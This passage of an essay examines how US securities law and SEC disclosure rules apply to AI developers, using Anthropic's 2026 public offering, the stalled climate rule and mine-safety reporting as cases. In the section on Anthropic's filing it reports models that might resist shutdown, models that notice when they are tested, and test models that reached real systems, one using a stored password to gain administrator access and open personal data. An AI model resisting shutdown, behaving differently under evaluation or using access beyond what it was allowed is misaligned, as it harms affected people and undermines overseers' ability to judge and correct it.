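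Safety claims are harder to disprove than claims about customers. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a court to call false, but "We test every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before release" is specific enough that a former employee could contradict it. Even then, the SEC would have to show that the claim mattered to investors, and shareholders who sued would have to show that they lost money because of it.

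Punishing AI-washing may even help the developers that AI safety advocates worry about. If investors had known that Nate's automation did not work, they might have put their $42 million into a company with working automation.

### Duties to disclose

The SEC has no general disclosure rule specific to AI. A public company must report material facts about its use of AI under the same rules that cover a factory fire or the loss of a big customer. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' interests, recommended more specific guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report any material effects it has on their operations and customers.

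SEC chair Paul Atkins prefers to rely on the traditional test of materiality, according to the American Bar Association. *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, October 2026) noted that the committee's proposal was not a Commission rule. The proposal was mainly about how ordinary companies use AI. Even if the SEC had adopted it in full, it would not have required a laboratory to publish the results of its tests for dangerous abilities.

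The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on October 30, 2026, that his staff was monitoring AI companies' disclosures. He stressed that the SEC did not want to interfere with innovation. Gesmer Updegrove expects the next cases to concern how AI companies finance their growth, including through circular deals. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* names two types of fraud that Woodcock's lawyers look for: using AI to trick people on social media, and failing to disclose properly how a company uses AI.

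One existing rule comes closer to addressing safety. In 2023 the SEC required public companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that make it work, its developer might have to disclose the theft. But the rule covers attacks on a company's own systems, so it would not clearly require the developer to report that its model had broken into a hospital's computers, though the general duty to disclose material risks might.

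SEC rules also protect people who report possible violations of securities law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. A researcher who knew that a laboratory had misled investors about a safety test could use these protections to report it, but the SEC would have nothing to investigate if the researcher merely thought the laboratory was moving too fast.

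### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is the clearest test so far of what a frontier developer discloses when it sells shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June 2026, filed publicly on October 26, and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, but does not appear to have published its documents.

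Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's draft filing. Those of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filled 38 pages when it went public in June. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models might resist being shut down, and that AI's contribution to AI research could make capabilities grow faster than the company can evaluate them. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes the draft's admission that models may notice when Anthropic is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

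Anthropic also reported that it had already delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It said four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet access. In one test, the model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organization's system and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight.

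A company has a legal reason to report past incidents as well as possible ones. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as a possibility when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. If Anthropic had warned only that its models might reach outside systems, shareholders could have made the same complaint.

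The disclosures cover risks to the business, as single materiality requires. Anthropic explains, for example, that a serious accident at any laboratory could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its business. The disclosures give little information about how likely such an accident is or how many people it might harm. Hindustan Times reports that the draft also gave no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work.

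Some readers wanted a much stronger warning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These positions are compatible, since a company can delay an unsafe model without holding back a safe one while rivals get ahead. But the promise is now a public statement to shareholders, and internal evidence that Anthropic was ignoring it could support a lawsuit.

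### The climate rule as the boundary

The SEC could try to require more disclosure. In March 2024 it voted 3–2 to make public companies report climate risks that were material to their business. Many larger companies would also have had to report their own greenhouse gas emissions if these were material. The SEC argued that investors already used this information and that companies were reporting it inconsistently, and it did not claim a mandate to reduce emissions.

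Republican-led states and business groups sued, arguing that the SEC was making climate policy. They invoked the major questions doctrine and said Congress had never authorized such a rule. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the case went on. In March 2025, after a change of administration, it voted to stop defending the rule. That September the judges paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. They did not decide whether the SEC had the authority to issue it, and no company has had to comply.

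The SEC's statutes let it require disclosure "in the public interest or for the protection of investors", but "public interest" here probably doesn't cover public safety in general. In 1976 the Supreme Court held, in a case about energy regulators, that the words "public interest" in a regulatory statute take their meaning from the purpose of that statute. The main purpose of securities law is to protect investors and keep markets honest.

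An AI disclosure rule limited to incidents and training delays that affect a developer's revenue would therefore be fairly easy to defend, since Anthropic itself told investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A rule that made every developer publish the computing power used for each training run, whether or not investors needed to know, would be much more like the climate rule, and opponents would say that the SEC was collecting data for AI policy.

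Congress can order disclosure for purposes beyond investor protection. In 2010 it required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An appeals court later ruled that requiring companies to say certain products had not been found "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. A law that made AI laboratories call their own models dangerous might fail for the same reason, while one that made them disclose factual test results would be easier to defend.

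### Whether disclosure makes money more expensive

Investors who learn of a new danger to a company will pay less for its shares. The earlier formula for a share price can include a yearly probability *p* of an event that leaves shareholders with nothing:

*price = dividend / (r + p − g)*.

In the earlier example, with a required return *r* of 8 percent and growth *g* of 5 percent, a share paying $3 was worth $100. If investors conclude from the company's disclosures that *p* is 0.5 percent, the price falls to about $86.

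A fall of that size would not have stopped Anthropic from raising the money it wanted. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83. At a price one-seventh lower, about $71, it would have had to sell roughly 160 million more to raise the same amount. The company had some 18 billion shares, worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so the existing owners would have given up less than 1 percent more of the company. Anthropic also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, according to thezvi.

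The offer price was above Anthropic's expected range of $70 to $78, and the sale raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. The sale shows that a company can describe its product as a possible danger to humanity and still complete the largest share sale on record. It does not prove that the warnings had no effect, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without them.

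Disclosure can even lower a company's cost of capital, since investors accept lower returns when they face less uncertainty. In a 1997 study, Christine Botosan found that companies that disclosed more had a lower cost of equity if few analysts followed them, but she found no such relationship for companies that many analysts followed. Few companies have received more attention than Anthropic, so it would probably gain little from further disclosure. But her findings give no reason to expect disclosure in general to make funding more expensive.

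There is better evidence that disclosure can change how carefully managers work. After an explosion killed 29 coal miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress made mine operators include their safety violations in their SEC reports. The violations were already public on a government website. In a 2017 paper, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with other mines, and found that the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11 percent and injuries by about 13 percent. Productivity also fell slightly.

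This result is encouraging for supporters of an AI disclosure rule, and the small loss of productivity was a kind of slowdown. But inspectors visit mines regularly and count violations the same way everywhere, while AI laboratories largely test their own models. A low number of reported incidents might mean only that a laboratory had not looked hard. The mining rule also came from Congress, not from the SEC's own reading of its mandate.

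### What liability adds

A false statement in a registration statement can be expensive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. In the simplest case, a buyer who still owns a share can recover

*min(price paid, offer price) − value when the suit begins*.

Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious incident and its shares were worth $50 when buyers sued. A person who bought at the $83 offer price could claim $33. A person who paid the opening price of $111.50 for one of the offered shares could also claim only $33, because the offer price caps the claim. If every share in the offering qualified, the claims would total about $32 billion, although Anthropic could reduce them by proving that something else had caused part of the fall in price.

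A possible bill of that size gives executives a strong reason to report incidents. It gives them much less reason to prevent incidents that they have properly warned about, because a company that discloses that it is racing has not misled its shareholders. The 93 pages of risk factors would help Anthropic defend itself if one of those risks came true. The compensation would go to investors, and people harmed by the model would have to sue under other laws.

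### Investors who know the risks and still want speed

Disclosure can slow AI only if investors dislike what they learn. Someone who buys shares in a frontier laboratory may well have concluded that the danger is real but the likely profits are worth it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu points out that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race toward more autonomous systems even though it admits that safety may fall behind. Once Anthropic has truthfully disclosed that risk, the SEC has no further grounds to object.

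The most extreme AI risk, human extinction, affects investors' choices least. If everyone died, a shareholder in an AI laboratory would be no worse off than someone who had put the same money into government bonds. The risk therefore reduces the expected returns on both assets by the same proportion, and whichever looked better before still looks better. Thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would perform identically in that case. Condon's diversified investors could still want all laboratories to slow down, but selling one laboratory's shares would do almost nothing to slow them.

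Shareholders who disagreed with Anthropic's pace could not outvote its founders, who jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. An independent trust can also choose a majority of the board. This structure may protect a decision to pause from impatient investors, who could read in the filing that pauses may cost them revenue, but it would equally protect a decision to go faster from investors alarmed by the filing's other risk factors.
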